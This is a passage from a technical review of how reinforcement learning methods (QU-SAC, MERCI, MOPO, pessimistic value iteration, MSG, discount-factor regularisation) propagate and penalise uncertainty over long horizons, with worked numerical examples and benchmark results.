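Luis and colleagues replaced the upper bound with an equation whose solution is the exact variance under the two conditions given earlier. In their small worked example, the earlier equation of Zhou and colleagues gives a variance of 21.3 at the starting state, which is 36 per cent above the true value of 15.7. To give 15.7, the exact equation must use a local uncertainty of −0.6 at that state. Where the conditions fail, a negative local term can lead to a negative variance. Luis and colleagues therefore set negative terms to zero in a test where states can recur, but allowed values down to −0.05 in one where they cannot.

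Luis and colleagues first tested the equation on small grids, with γ = 0.99 and an optimism weight of 1. In one test, an agent had to find a large reward in a building of seven rooms. The agent could revisit squares, so the no-recurrence condition did not hold, but the equation still gave the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes. An agent that measured uncertainty by sampling five plausible models and comparing their values did much worse, which the researchers attribute to its larger variance estimates.

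The sampled models may well have estimated the variance more accurately, even though their estimates were larger. Each sampled model uses the same transition probabilities every time the agent returns to a square, so the disagreement between models includes the shared errors that the recursion leaves out. In the loop of the previous section, the recursion gave 0.91 when the true figure was about 7.9. The recursion's smaller estimates may simply have made learning faster. Regret measures how useful an uncertainty estimate is for exploring, not its accuracy.

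### QU-SAC

For robot control, where states are continuous, Luis and colleagues built QU-SAC on soft actor-critic, a standard method in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate Q. QU-SAC trains five models of the environment and gives each its own critic, which learns from short simulated runs of that model alone. A further network learns U from the target

γ² × local uncertainty + γ² × U at the next step

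The actor then maximises the average critic's value plus a weight times √U. The weight is +1 when the agent explores online and −1 when it learns offline, which is β = 1 in the notation used here.

Because U can vary over several orders of magnitude, the network learns log(1 + U) instead, a compression borrowed from DreamerV3. A target of 100 becomes 4.6 and a target of 10,000 becomes 9.2. Luis and colleagues find that this makes training easier, but it also biases the estimate downwards when the targets for a state vary. If they are 0 and 99 equally often, their mean is 49.5, but the network learns the mean of the compressed targets, which converts back to 9. The estimate of √U is then 3 instead of about 7.

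The compression doesn't help with very small targets, because it leaves them almost unchanged. The theory's local term measures how much the next states predicted by the five models differ in value under the average critic. Instead of their own exact term, Luis and colleagues estimated the version used by Zhou and colleagues, which is never smaller. It averaged only about 0.001 across many environments. At γ = 0.99, a constant 0.001 accumulates to a variance of 0.049, or a standard deviation of 0.22. An agent that earns 1 per step has a value of 100, so a penalty of 0.22 would hardly affect it.

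The local term can be tiny even when the critics disagree strongly. Suppose one critic values three neighbouring states at 40, 50 and 60, and another values them at 60, 50 and 40. The critics differ by 20 on the first and last states, but their average is 50 for all three. It therefore makes no difference which of the three states a model predicts, and the local term is zero.

Luis and colleagues therefore replaced the local term with the variance of the critics' estimates at the current state and action. This variance is larger than the term it replaced, and it takes less computation because it needs no predictions from the environment models. They describe the result as an upper bound on the variance of the value.

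### Counting the future twice

A critic estimates the whole discounted return, so disagreement between critics already includes uncertainty accumulated over many steps. It also includes errors that recur at every step, because each critic learns from a single model. QU-SAC treats this disagreement as if it came from one step and accumulates it over the future again. If the critics' variance is constant, the recursion multiplies it by γ²/(1−γ²). The table gives these factors and the penalty at β = 1 if the critics' standard deviation is 5 per cent of the value.

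| γ | H | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation multiplied by | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49 | 7.0 | 35% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499 | 22 | 112% |

At γ = 0.99, a weight of 1 on the accumulated uncertainty is equivalent to a weight of 7 on the critics' disagreement. The penalty weight has to compensate for this factor, which grows as √(H/2). At H = 1,000 and a weight of 1, an agent whose critics differ by 5 per cent would choose a fallback with zero value over continuing.

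Constant variance is a simplification, since a policy accumulates much less variance if it soon returns to familiar states and more if it is heading for unfamiliar ones. The recursion can therefore indicate upcoming uncertainty in states where the critics do not yet disagree. Luis and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind in online exploration. In a pendulum swing-up task with rewards only near the top, an agent that ignored uncertainty did not explore enough to find the reward. An agent that used the critics' variance directly succeeded on some seeds, and one that accumulated that variance succeeded consistently. Across six such tasks, the agent that accumulated variance did best in four.

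Both versions used a weight of 1, though, so the accumulated version also had a larger exploration bonus. Running the direct version with a weight of about 7 would have helped separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of a larger bonus.

### The offline scores

The same difficulty affects the offline results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Luis and colleagues used twelve datasets with five seeds each, and scaled scores so that 100 is roughly expert level. QU-SAC averaged 70.2. Their own implementation of MOPO, an earlier method that subtracts a penalty at every step, averaged 66.8, and the published average for CBOP, a stronger method, was 79.3. Luis and colleagues give γ = 0.99 for the small grids but list no discount factor for the neural-network agents. Soft actor-critic also usually uses 0.99, in which case a constant disagreement would produce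 the sevenfold penalty described above.

The score of 70.2 belongs to a version with a second source of pessimism. For each environment model it trains two critics and always uses the lower of their estimates. Luis and colleagues also ran every variant with a single critic per model, which leaves the uncertainty penalty as the only source of pessimism:

| Treatment of uncertainty | One critic per model | Lower of two critics |
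|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Critics' variance used directly | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Critics' variance accumulated (QU-SAC) | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| MOPO, own implementation | 52.1 | 66.8 |

In the right-hand column, QU-SAC does no better than an agent with no uncertainty penalty. Taking the lower of two estimates already provides enough caution, partly because it happens inside the training target. Each deduction also lowers the estimates for earlier states, scaled by γ per step, so the deductions add up much as summed standard deviations do. An extra penalty can then make the agent too cautious. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, QU-SAC scored 102.0 with one critic per model and 86.2 with two. Luis and colleagues, who kept the penalty's weight at −1 throughout, suggest that a smaller weight would have helped because the accumulated estimates are larger.

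The left-hand column is stronger evidence for the method. Accumulating the variance raises the average from 55.8 to 70.4, but most of the gain comes from the four Hopper datasets, where the average rises from 48.1 to 85.5. On the other eight it rises from 59.6 to 62.8. Both penalties again have the same weight, so a direct penalty several times as strong might have produced part of this gain. The results show that a penalty based on uncertainty alone can be enough for offline learning, but not that the penalty has to come from an uncertainty Bellman equation.

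### Language models: adding variances over thousands of tokens

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The next state is the longer text, so there is no uncertainty about transitions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, use this to simplify the uncertainty Bellman equation for their exploration method, MERCI. The Q_max² term disappears, leaving only uncertainty about rewards, summed over the response without discounting.

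The method estimates this uncertainty from novelty. Each time a text state occurs, it draws 20 new random numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict them from the state. The network's best prediction is their average over all visits to that state. The average of n such draws has an expected square of 1/n, so the square of the network's output estimates the inverse visit count. Similar states share their counts. Novelty is only a stand-in for the uncertainty here, because in these mathematics tasks the model receives a single reward, at the end.

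Zhang and colleagues add the variances and take the square root, citing the chain argument of O'Donoghue and colleagues. For a response of 3,072 tokens, the longest they allow in mathematics, with a variance of 1 at every token, this gives 55. Adding standard deviations would give 3,072. But the bonus they use doesn't grow with length, because they divide the sum by the length of the response before taking the root. Before dividing, they keep only the most novel 30 per cent of tokens (20 per cent for database queries) and discard isolated ones. They then standardise the bonus across the eight responses to the same question, set negative values to zero, and cap its effect so it cannot outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Standardising removes any common factor, so the rule for adding up uncertainty affects only which responses count as more novel than others.

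That may be why the choice of rule makes so little difference in their tests. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 40.5 per cent without the bonus, 41.9 with summed standard deviations and 42.2 with summed variances. The share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts was 65.8, 66.2 and 67.4 per cent respectively. Nearly all of the variance rule's 1.2-point lead on this second measure comes from two benchmarks of only 30 problems each, where it solved one more problem than the other rule on each. Filtering mattered more than the choice of rule. When Zhang and colleagues stopped removing irrelevant content such as stray program code, both measures fell below those of the model without a bonus.

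### Imagined states and learned preferences

*Mind Dreamer* applies γ² to information gain, the amount the world model is expected to learn from an observation. Its generator proposes starting states for the agent's imagined trajectories, so the agent can practise from situations it has not yet met. The generator favours states with high value and high accumulated uncertainty, where information gain is the local uncertainty term. The earlier argument for γ² applies to variances, and information gain does not rescale in the same way. It is roughly proportional to a variance for small errors, where the argument can carry over, but it grows only logarithmically for large errors.

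The system also adds the accumulated uncertainty directly to the value, without taking a square root, and gives each its own weight. If the local term is constant, this uncertainty grows as H/2 instead of √(H/2), which is the same rate as the value of a steady reward. Doubling every standard deviation would multiply the contribution of a variance-like term by four. The reported average speed-up of 1.67 times over DreamerV3 is for the complete system, so it provides little evidence about the choice of γ².

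In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) return to adding standard deviations. Their agent learns its reward model from comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviours, and it explores by planning K steps ahead with learned models. It scores each plan by summing the discounted predicted rewards and the discounted standard deviations of the reward and transition models, then adding the estimated value after step K and a bonus for that value's uncertainty. In the theory, they assume that this final uncertainty is proportional to the discounted sum of all later standard deviations. The working agent instead estimates it from disagreement within an ensemble of value networks and adds it only once, which avoids the double accumulation of QU-SAC.

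Nabail and colleagues add standard deviations, which helps them prove that the score is optimistic for every policy with high probability, even if the model errors along a plan are all in the same direction. However, the resulting guarantee is loose, because the bound on total regret grows with K³. Increasing K from 7 to 11 makes the bound nearly four times as large, but performance improved on the three tasks where they report this change.

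The √K overstatement from the two-action chain matters less here, because the plans being compared all have the same number of steps. The weights can absorb a common factor because the agent adjusts them during training. A weight falls when the current policy chooses actions with more uncertainty than a slowly updated copy of the policy would, and rises when it chooses actions with less. Adding standard deviations instead of variances can still change the ranking of plans. Suppose one plan has seven steps, each with standard deviation 1, and another of the same length has only one uncertain step, with standard deviation 3. Adding standard deviations gives 7 for the first plan and 3 for the second, so an explorer prefers the first. Adding variances and taking the square root gives 2.6 and 3, so it prefers the second.

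The methods therefore produce very different magnitudes from the same local uncertainty. The table uses a local term of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99 wherever the method discounts. For Nabail and colleagues' method, the table uses their theoretical assumption about the final value.

| Method | What accumulates | Total before weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues, Atari | Inverse visit counts, with γ², then the root | 7.1 | 0.01 |
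| Luis and colleagues, QU-SAC | Variance of the critics, with γ², then the root | 7.0 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MERCI | Novelty per token, divided by length, then the root | at most 1 | up to 0.4, after standardising |
| *Mind Dreamer* | Information gain, with γ², no root | 50 | fixed share of the score |
| Nabail and colleagues, UBP2 | Standard deviations, with γ | 100 | adjusted in training |

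A fixed weight β suits only the discount factor it was tuned for. If QU-SAC moved from γ = 0.99 to DreamerV3's 0.997, the multiplier on a constant critic disagreement would rise from 7.0 to 12.9. To keep the penalty at the same multiple of that disagreement, β would have to fall from 1 to about 0.54. Otherwise, the agent would become more cautious even if its data and its critics' disagreement stayed the same.

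## Offline learning with a penalty at every step

QU-SAC calculates uncertainty separately from value and combines the two only when the actor compares actions. Other offline methods subtract a penalty inside the Bellman equation, every time the agent updates an estimate:

lowered value now = estimated reward + γ × lowered value of the next state − penalty

The penalty at each step lowers that state's estimated value, and this reduction carries back to the states before it. The current state's estimate therefore loses the discounted sum of penalties along the whole plan, which can be very large over a long horizon. But the resulting guarantee holds regardless of how the errors at different steps are related.

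### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed an algorithm of this kind, pessimistic value iteration. It learns from n recorded episodes of a task with a fixed length of K steps and no discounting, in which every reward lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, repeating four operations:

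1. Estimate from the data each action's reward plus the lowered value of the state that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty that depends on how well the data cover that state and action.
3. If the result is below 0 or above the number of steps left, move it to the nearer limit.
4. Choose the action with the highest result and pass that result back to the previous step.

The only condition on the penalty is that, with high probability, it must be at least as large as the error in the first operation for every state, action and step at once. Jin and colleagues use a formula of this kind that already existed for online agents, the bonus that rewards exploration, and reverse its sign.

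They argue that a penalty is needed because of a selection effect they call spurious correlation. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of an action worth 1 and a single trial of each of 20 actions worth 0, and each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 single-trial estimates exceeds 1 about 97 per cent of the time, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate nearly always picks one worth 0. Subtracting three standard errors from each estimate lowers the good action's by 0.03 and each of the others by 3, so the agent almost never makes this mistake.

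If the condition holds, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The factor of two arises because an estimate can be too low by the full penalty before the algorithm subtracts the penalty. Penalties elsewhere do not enter the bound, so poor coverage of the rest of the task does not weaken it. But if the records never include the best path, more of the same data won't help. Steier notes more generally that when the records cover none of the states a target policy visits, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

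### Where the two factors of the horizon come from

When each state-action pair has its own table entry, the penalty is roughly β/√N, where N is the number of times that pair appears in the data at that step. Jin and colleagues set β proportional to K because the first operation averages N totals between 0 and K, and such an average can easily be off by about K/√N.

For example, a task might have three steps, each with a reward of 1, and 100 records of each step. If the remaining constants in β equal 1, the penalty is 3/√100 = 0.3 at every step.

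| Step | Reward plus next lowered value | After the penalty | Value without penalties | Total deducted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 |

The total penalty of 0.9 equals K²/√N. One factor of K comes from the size of each penalty and the other from the number of penalties. An agent that treated the three errors as independent and subtracted their combined standard deviation once would deduct only 0.3 × √3, or 0.52.

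If the task is ten steps long and the agent has 100 records of each step, the penalty is 10/√100 = 1. This cancels the whole reward, so the lowered value is 0 at every step. The agent needs more than K² records of each step to assign this steady reward a positive value. Raising negative results to 0 does not help much, because a well-recorded action then ties with actions the agent knows nothing about.

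Jin and colleagues prove the same scaling for tasks that an agent describes with d features. If the data cover the best path well, the loss is at most of order d^1.5 × K²/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. K² is the fastest of the growth rates worked out earlier, which occurs when uncertainty is as large as possible at every step and the standard deviations add. They also prove that on some problems no algorithm can achieve a loss below a constant times the sum of the 1/√N terms along the best path. That sum grows with K, but it lacks the extra factor of K in each penalty and a factor of d, so the theorem doesn't settle whether penalties have to be that large.

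Part of the factor d arises because the algorithm uses the same records to estimate successive steps. Jin and colleagues show that dividing the episodes into K groups, one for each step, removes a factor of √d from β. But each group then has only n/K episodes, which makes every penalty √K times larger. By this arithmetic, splitting the data reduces the penalties only when there are more features than steps.

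*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the algorithm with discounting, so a lower γ shrinks the penalties as well as the values.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, put the penalty into the reward itself. Their method trains a model of the environment on the recorded data and then trains a policy inside the model, on the reward

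r − λu

where u is an upper limit on the model's error at the current state and action. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward, and its Bellman equation then accumulates the penalties automatically. The penalised value is the discounted sum of rewards minus λ times the discounted sum of u.

The theoretical size of λ comes from an exact identity. The difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality is γ times a discounted sum, along the model's trajectories, of the errors in the expected next value. Those errors depend on the true value function, which nobody knows. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with the largest value possible, r_max × H, which gives

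λ = γ × r_max × H

They measure u by adding up the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. A model that puts half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states has u = 0.01. With r_max = 1, an error of this size at every step leads to the following penalties:

| γ | H | λ | Penalty per step | Sum of penalties | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10 |
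| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 9.99 | 9,990 | 1,000 |

The sum grows as H², as in pessimistic value iteration. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), which applies MOPO to recommender systems, gives the resulting guarantee. The learned policy's return is at least the best policy's return minus 2λ times the best policy's accumulated u. In the example, this allows a loss of 198 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between −1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the guarantee rules out very little.

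In the machine example, λ is about four times too large. With p = γ = 0.99 and 1,000 observations, an error of one standard deviation in the breakdown rate changes the value by about 7.9, while MOPO's penalties for that error add up to 31. The ratio is also about four at H = 10 and H = 1,000, so for this machine the total penalty grows with the horizon at about the same rate as the error in value. If the designer uses the fact that rewards cannot be negative, λ halves and the penalties add up to about 16, twice the change in value.

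When the machine can be repaired, a breakdown lowers the value by only 8 or 9 units, but λ is still set as if every wrong prediction could lower it by the whole possible range. At H = 100, the penalties add up to 57 for an error that changes the value by 2.4. At H = 1,000, they add up to about 5,700, while the value is 910 and the error changes it by 26. The theoretical weight is therefore reasonable when mistakes have permanent consequences, but far too large when the agent can recover from them.

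### Why practitioners tune the weight

The theorem requires a valid upper limit on the error in the model's probabilities, which an agent cannot compute from its data. As *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes, the working version of MOPO instead trains several networks, uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts for the next state as u, and treats λ as a setting to tune. A standard deviation of positions and speeds is on a different scale from a difference between probabilities, so γ × r_max × H no longer gives even an upper limit on the right weight.

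The substitute also measures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. Each network's predicted standard deviation estimates the noise in the environment, whereas epistemic uncertainty would appear as disagreement between the networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives r − λu as the generic penalised reward. It describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically based on disagreement, but the original MOPO used predicted noise.

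In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested six such substitutes against the model's real errors. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, so that the policies learned to exploit its mistakes. They then took the simulated runs of the policies that exploited the model most, replayed them in the true simulator, and compared each predicted next state with the real one. MOPO's penalty had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.58 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and 0.73 on Hopper. The overall standard deviation of the ensemble, which combines predicted noise with disagreement, reached 0.61 and 0.79. Two other penalties from earlier work had almost no correlation with the error on HalfCheetah.

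Even the best substitute therefore ranks many errors wrongly. Each substitute has its own scale and spread, so a weight tuned for one does not carry over to another. Lu and colleagues also found that larger penalties usually improved performance when combined with much longer simulated runs. With one setting held at the same value in all environments, performance was 43 per cent better than that of a method using its earlier settings, which were chosen by grid search. So hand-tuned penalties can also be too small, even if the theoretical ones look excessive.

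### One shared target or a target for each network

Many offline agents have no model of the environment and train an ensemble of networks that each estimate Q. They can make the ensemble pessimistic in two ways. With a shared target, the agent lowers the ensemble's estimate for the next state and trains every network towards this lowered value, which amounts to a penalty at every step. With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state, and the agent subtracts the networks' disagreement once, when it chooses an action.

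Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, derived both lower estimates for very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A matrix C describes how much a network's prediction at each next state depends on the values it has fitted to the recorded states. Repeated updates combine the powers of C into

B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

Let e be the part of a prediction that comes from a network's starting weights instead of the data. After many updates, both methods arrive at the same average estimate without pessimism, and the amounts they subtract from it are

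shared target: B × √E[e²]

independent targets: √E[(B × e)²]

A shared target accumulates the standard deviations of the local errors, whereas independent targets accumulate the errors themselves, including any correlation between them, and take the standard deviation at the end. If a plan passes through a long series of states with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the deduction at γ = 0.99 is 100σ with a shared target and 7.1σ with independent ones. If all the errors are identical, the deduction is 100σ with either.

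So far the shared target has only been too cautious, but it can also raise the estimate when B contains negative numbers. B can have negative entries because a network that extrapolates can lower its prediction in one place when a value rises in another. For example, a straight line through two points at x = 0 and x = 1, with heights y₀ and y₁, predicts 2y₀ − y₁ at x = −1, so raising y₁ lowers the prediction. Suppose B gives weight 1 to an error with standard deviation 0.5, and weight −0.6 to an independent error with standard deviation 1. The shared-target deduction is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and subtracting it raises the estimate. With independent targets the deduction is a standard deviation, so it can never be negative. Here it is √(0.25 + 0.36) = 0.78.

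Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to check how easily this happens. Each used linear models, five episodes of five steps and γ = 0.5. They discarded runs in which the updates might diverge. In 221 runs, the shared target produced an optimistic estimate for at least one state and action. The rewards and transitions were random noise in 60 dimensions, so the result shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in real tasks. In another small test, with γ = 0.99 and a gap in the data, shared targets approximated the independent lower estimates fairly well.

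### The maze results

Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG, an agent that uses independent targets, and tested it on D4RL. In the benchmark's antmaze tasks, a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze using only records of earlier runs along arbitrary paths, with a reward only near the goal. A single record may not contain the whole route, so the agent has to combine pieces of several. IQL was the strongest earlier method without a specialised hierarchy, and its scores come from the IQL paper.

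| Dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small maze, diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium maze, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium maze, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large maze, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Changing two lines of code turns MSG into an agent with shared targets. On the medium and large mazes, that agent failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks, whether it used the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation or the lowest estimate in the ensemble. On simpler running and hopping tasks, using the lowest of four estimates worked about as well as MSG, which fits the good results Luis and colleagues got with QU-SAC's critics when they used the lower of two estimates. Increasing the ensemble from 4 to 64 networks made the lowest-estimate version much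 worse on 7 of the 12 datasets but did not change MSG's scores.

The gap on the mazes is too wide to be luck, although the shared-target agents had two random seeds per setting and MSG had five. Ghasemipour and colleagues see it as confirmation of their theory, in which shared targets can become optimistic. Excessive caution would also explain the gap, since the robot must cross a whole maze for one reward, and the penalties at every step could easily add up to more than that reward. Benchmark scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

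MSG also involves tuning. Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best settings for each dataset, with β at 4 or 8. On most mazes they add a second source of pessimism, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

The networks' disagreement also leaves out part of the epistemic uncertainty, because the networks all learn from the same records and differ only in their starting weights. In the machine example, every network would fit the same observed breakdown rate and arrive at the same value, so the ensemble would show no disagreement even though the true standard deviation is 7.9. Independent targets propagate uncertainty from gaps in the data, but they do not account for the uncertainty in a well-fitted estimate based on only ten breakdowns.

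### Is a penalty at every step too large?

The best argument for these penalties is that the agent searches for the policy with the highest estimated value. An error margin that is right for a policy fixed in advance can be wrong for the policy chosen by this search, because the chosen policy is often the one whose value is most overestimated. MOPO's lower bound holds for every policy, and pessimistic value iteration covers every state and action at once, so both guarantees remain valid after the search. Neither guarantee assumes that errors are independent or that states never recur. The uncertainty Bellman equation assumes both, which is why it gave 0.91 for the machine when the answer was 7.9.

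*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the method "pointwise pessimism" and gives a simple proof by induction that its value estimates are not too high. If the next state's estimate is not too high, the current state's is not either, provided the agent has subtracted at least as much as the error it could have made. The same work describes an alternative, PSPI, which looks for a minimum value function for each policy as a whole. PSPI is efficient with linear features, but it is unclear whether it is feasible in general.

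A guarantee that returns will not fall below −9,000 is useless when no policy can do worse than −1,000. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the data contain expert behaviour, although in theory good uncertainty estimates and a well-tuned λ should lead only to safe improvements on the recorded behaviour. An algorithm with a useless guarantee may still choose well, because large deductions cause most of their harm when a long plan competes with a short one or with a known fallback.

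Recent theory reduces the penalties while keeping the guarantee. For offline learning, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses Bernstein-style penalties, which depend on how much the next state's value varies instead of on its largest possible value. By the law of total variance, the main part of such penalties adds up to order K^1.5 instead of K². The reduction would be much greater for the repairable machine, because its next state's value hardly varies.

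*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error in its proof. The penalty is a multiple of estimated uncertainty where the data provide support, and the largest possible value elsewhere. Applying this larger penalty at every step would count the same failure many times, so the proof instead uses the probability that a plan ever leaves the supported region. MOReL, which appeared at the same time as MOPO, applied a similar idea by ending a simulated run once the uncertainty passed a threshold. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the data early and never returning. With γ = 0.99 and a largest value of 100, applying the penalty at every step subtracts up to 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100, the plan's entire value, while applying it once subtracts 1.

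Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, whereas a hard threshold ends the run before the agent can return.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets the usual penalty as protection against an opponent who can replace the agent's model with a worse one, as long as the average change across the states the policy visits stays within a limit. The paper's own method uses no penalty.

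## Training offline agents with a lower discount factor

Shortening the horizon reduces the total penalty that accumulates over it, so a designer who finds that total too large can lower γ instead of changing the penalty. The agent then trains with this lower γ, called the guidance discount factor, while the designer still judges the finished policy by a higher evaluation discount factor, γₑ. Below, h = 1/(1−γ) is the training horizon and Hₑ = 1/(1−γₑ) is the evaluation horizon.

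Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with little data can do better by training at a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate it. Hu, Yang and colleagues extended the argument to pessimistic offline agents in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

### The optimal training horizon

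The argument takes four steps, for rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Take the policy that is best at the evaluation horizon. At the training horizon its value is lower by at most Hₑ − h, because the weights on future rewards add up to h instead of Hₑ.
2. The policy that is best at the training horizon does at least as well there.
3. The learned policy falls short of that one by an estimation error. For pessimistic value iteration, this error is at most A·h².
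4. Going back to the evaluation horizon can only raise the learned policy's value, because no reward is negative.

Together these steps give

loss ≤ A·h² + Hₑ − h

The factor A collects everything apart from the horizon. It rises with the number of features and with poor coverage of the best policy's path, and it falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions (ignoring logarithms). The bound is lowest where its slope is zero, at h = 1/(2A), or at Hₑ if 1/(2A) is longer than that. Four times as much data halves A and so doubles the best training horizon. With γₑ = 0.99:

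| Data | A | Best h | Best γ | Bound at the best h | Bound at h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.02 | 25 | 0.96 | 87.5 | 200 |
| 4N | 0.01 | 50 | 0.98 | 75 | 100 |
| 16N | 0.005 | 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

The evaluation horizon Hₑ affects the best h only by capping it. An agent with A = 0.005 should train at h = 100 even if the designer evaluates it at Hₑ = 1,000. It would need 100 times as much data before the best h under the bound reached 1,000.

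These guarantees are weak, since no policy can lose more than 100 when Hₑ = 100. At its lowest point the bound equals Hₑ − h/2, so whenever it favours a shorter horizon it also allows a loss of more than half the largest possible value. Much of the slack comes from the term Hₑ − h, which counts all the reward the agent ignores as lost. Hu and colleagues say this term is usually very loose. If the best policy is the same at a discount factor of 0.95 as at 0.99, training at 0.95 causes no loss, but the term still adds 80 to the bound.

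The doubling rule also depends on the error growing as h². If the error grows as h^1.5 instead, as in the machine with one unknown breakdown rate, the best horizon is 4/(9A²), which quadruples when the data quadruple. If the error grows only as h, both parts of the bound are linear in h, so the best choice is the full horizon when A is below 1 and γ = 0 when A is above 1. By this argument, an intermediate training horizon makes sense only when uncertainty grows faster than value as the horizon lengthens. Under the same condition, a longer horizon makes a pessimistic agent timid about a steady reward.

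### Random problems and cross-validation

Jiang and colleagues derived their version of the bound for an agent that subtracts no penalty and plans as if its estimated model were true. They explain that a short horizon helps by reducing overfitting. At γ = 0, assuming no ties, the only optimal policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible transition rule, so the agent has more candidates and is more likely to pick one that looks good by chance.

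The number of candidate policies has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm under a square root. With ten states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, going from one candidate to all 1,024 possible policies raises the error term by 43 per cent, while raising γ from 0 to 0.99 increases the factor h² 10,000-fold. At least in this bound, a short horizon helps mainly because errors add up over fewer steps.

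In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with γₑ = 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each ten steps long. The best guidance discount factor averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data in nearly every problem.

A discount factor of 0.65 means a horizon of about three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. The bound favours an even lower discount factor. Fifty trajectories give about 25 observations of each state-action pair, and with that many, the theorem's constants make A about 1 and the best choice γ = 0. A falls to 0.005 only once the agent has about 1.1 million observations of every pair. The bound therefore indicates which direction to move γ, but not what value to choose. The random problems probably favour short horizons too, because each action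 leads to one of five states picked at random from the ten, so its consequences fade within a few steps. An agent that had to cross a maze would gain less from a three-step horizon.

Since A is unknown in practice, the designer needs another way to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation. They split the recorded transitions into three parts, trained policies on two of them with each candidate γ, and scored the policies at γₑ in a model built from the third. Averaged over 10,000 random problems, cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, while no single γ did well at all of them. The scores are biased, though, because a model built from a few transitions looks less random than the real environment, which can inflate the scores of short-sighted policies.

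Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to agents that infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Their bound has the same two parts, A·h² and Hₑ − h, and A falls as the number of expert decisions grows. They therefore learn the reward and the horizon together, again by cross-validation, and report that results on four tasks agree with the theory.

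### A lower discount factor as worst-case planning

Hu and colleagues also prove that lowering γ is itself a kind of pessimism. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, an adversary can send the agent to any state instead of the one it would have reached. The adversary always picks the worst state, whose value is V_min. An action is then worth

reward + γₑ(1−ε) × expected next value + γₑε × V_min

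The last term is the same for every action in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The rest is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of (1−ε)γₑ. An agent trained at 0.95 instead of 0.99 therefore learns the best policy against an adversary with ε = 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4 per cent, which strikes once every 25 steps on average.

Any redirection that is the same for every state and action produces the same policy as the adversary's, as Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024), which extends their earlier paper *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023). The redirection could send the agent to a random state or to the best one. In the example, γₑε is 0.04, so landing in a state worth 50 adds 2 to the value of every action, and landing in one worth 0 adds nothing. The ranking of actions is the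 same either way, so a lower γ can be described equally well as worst-case or best-case planning.

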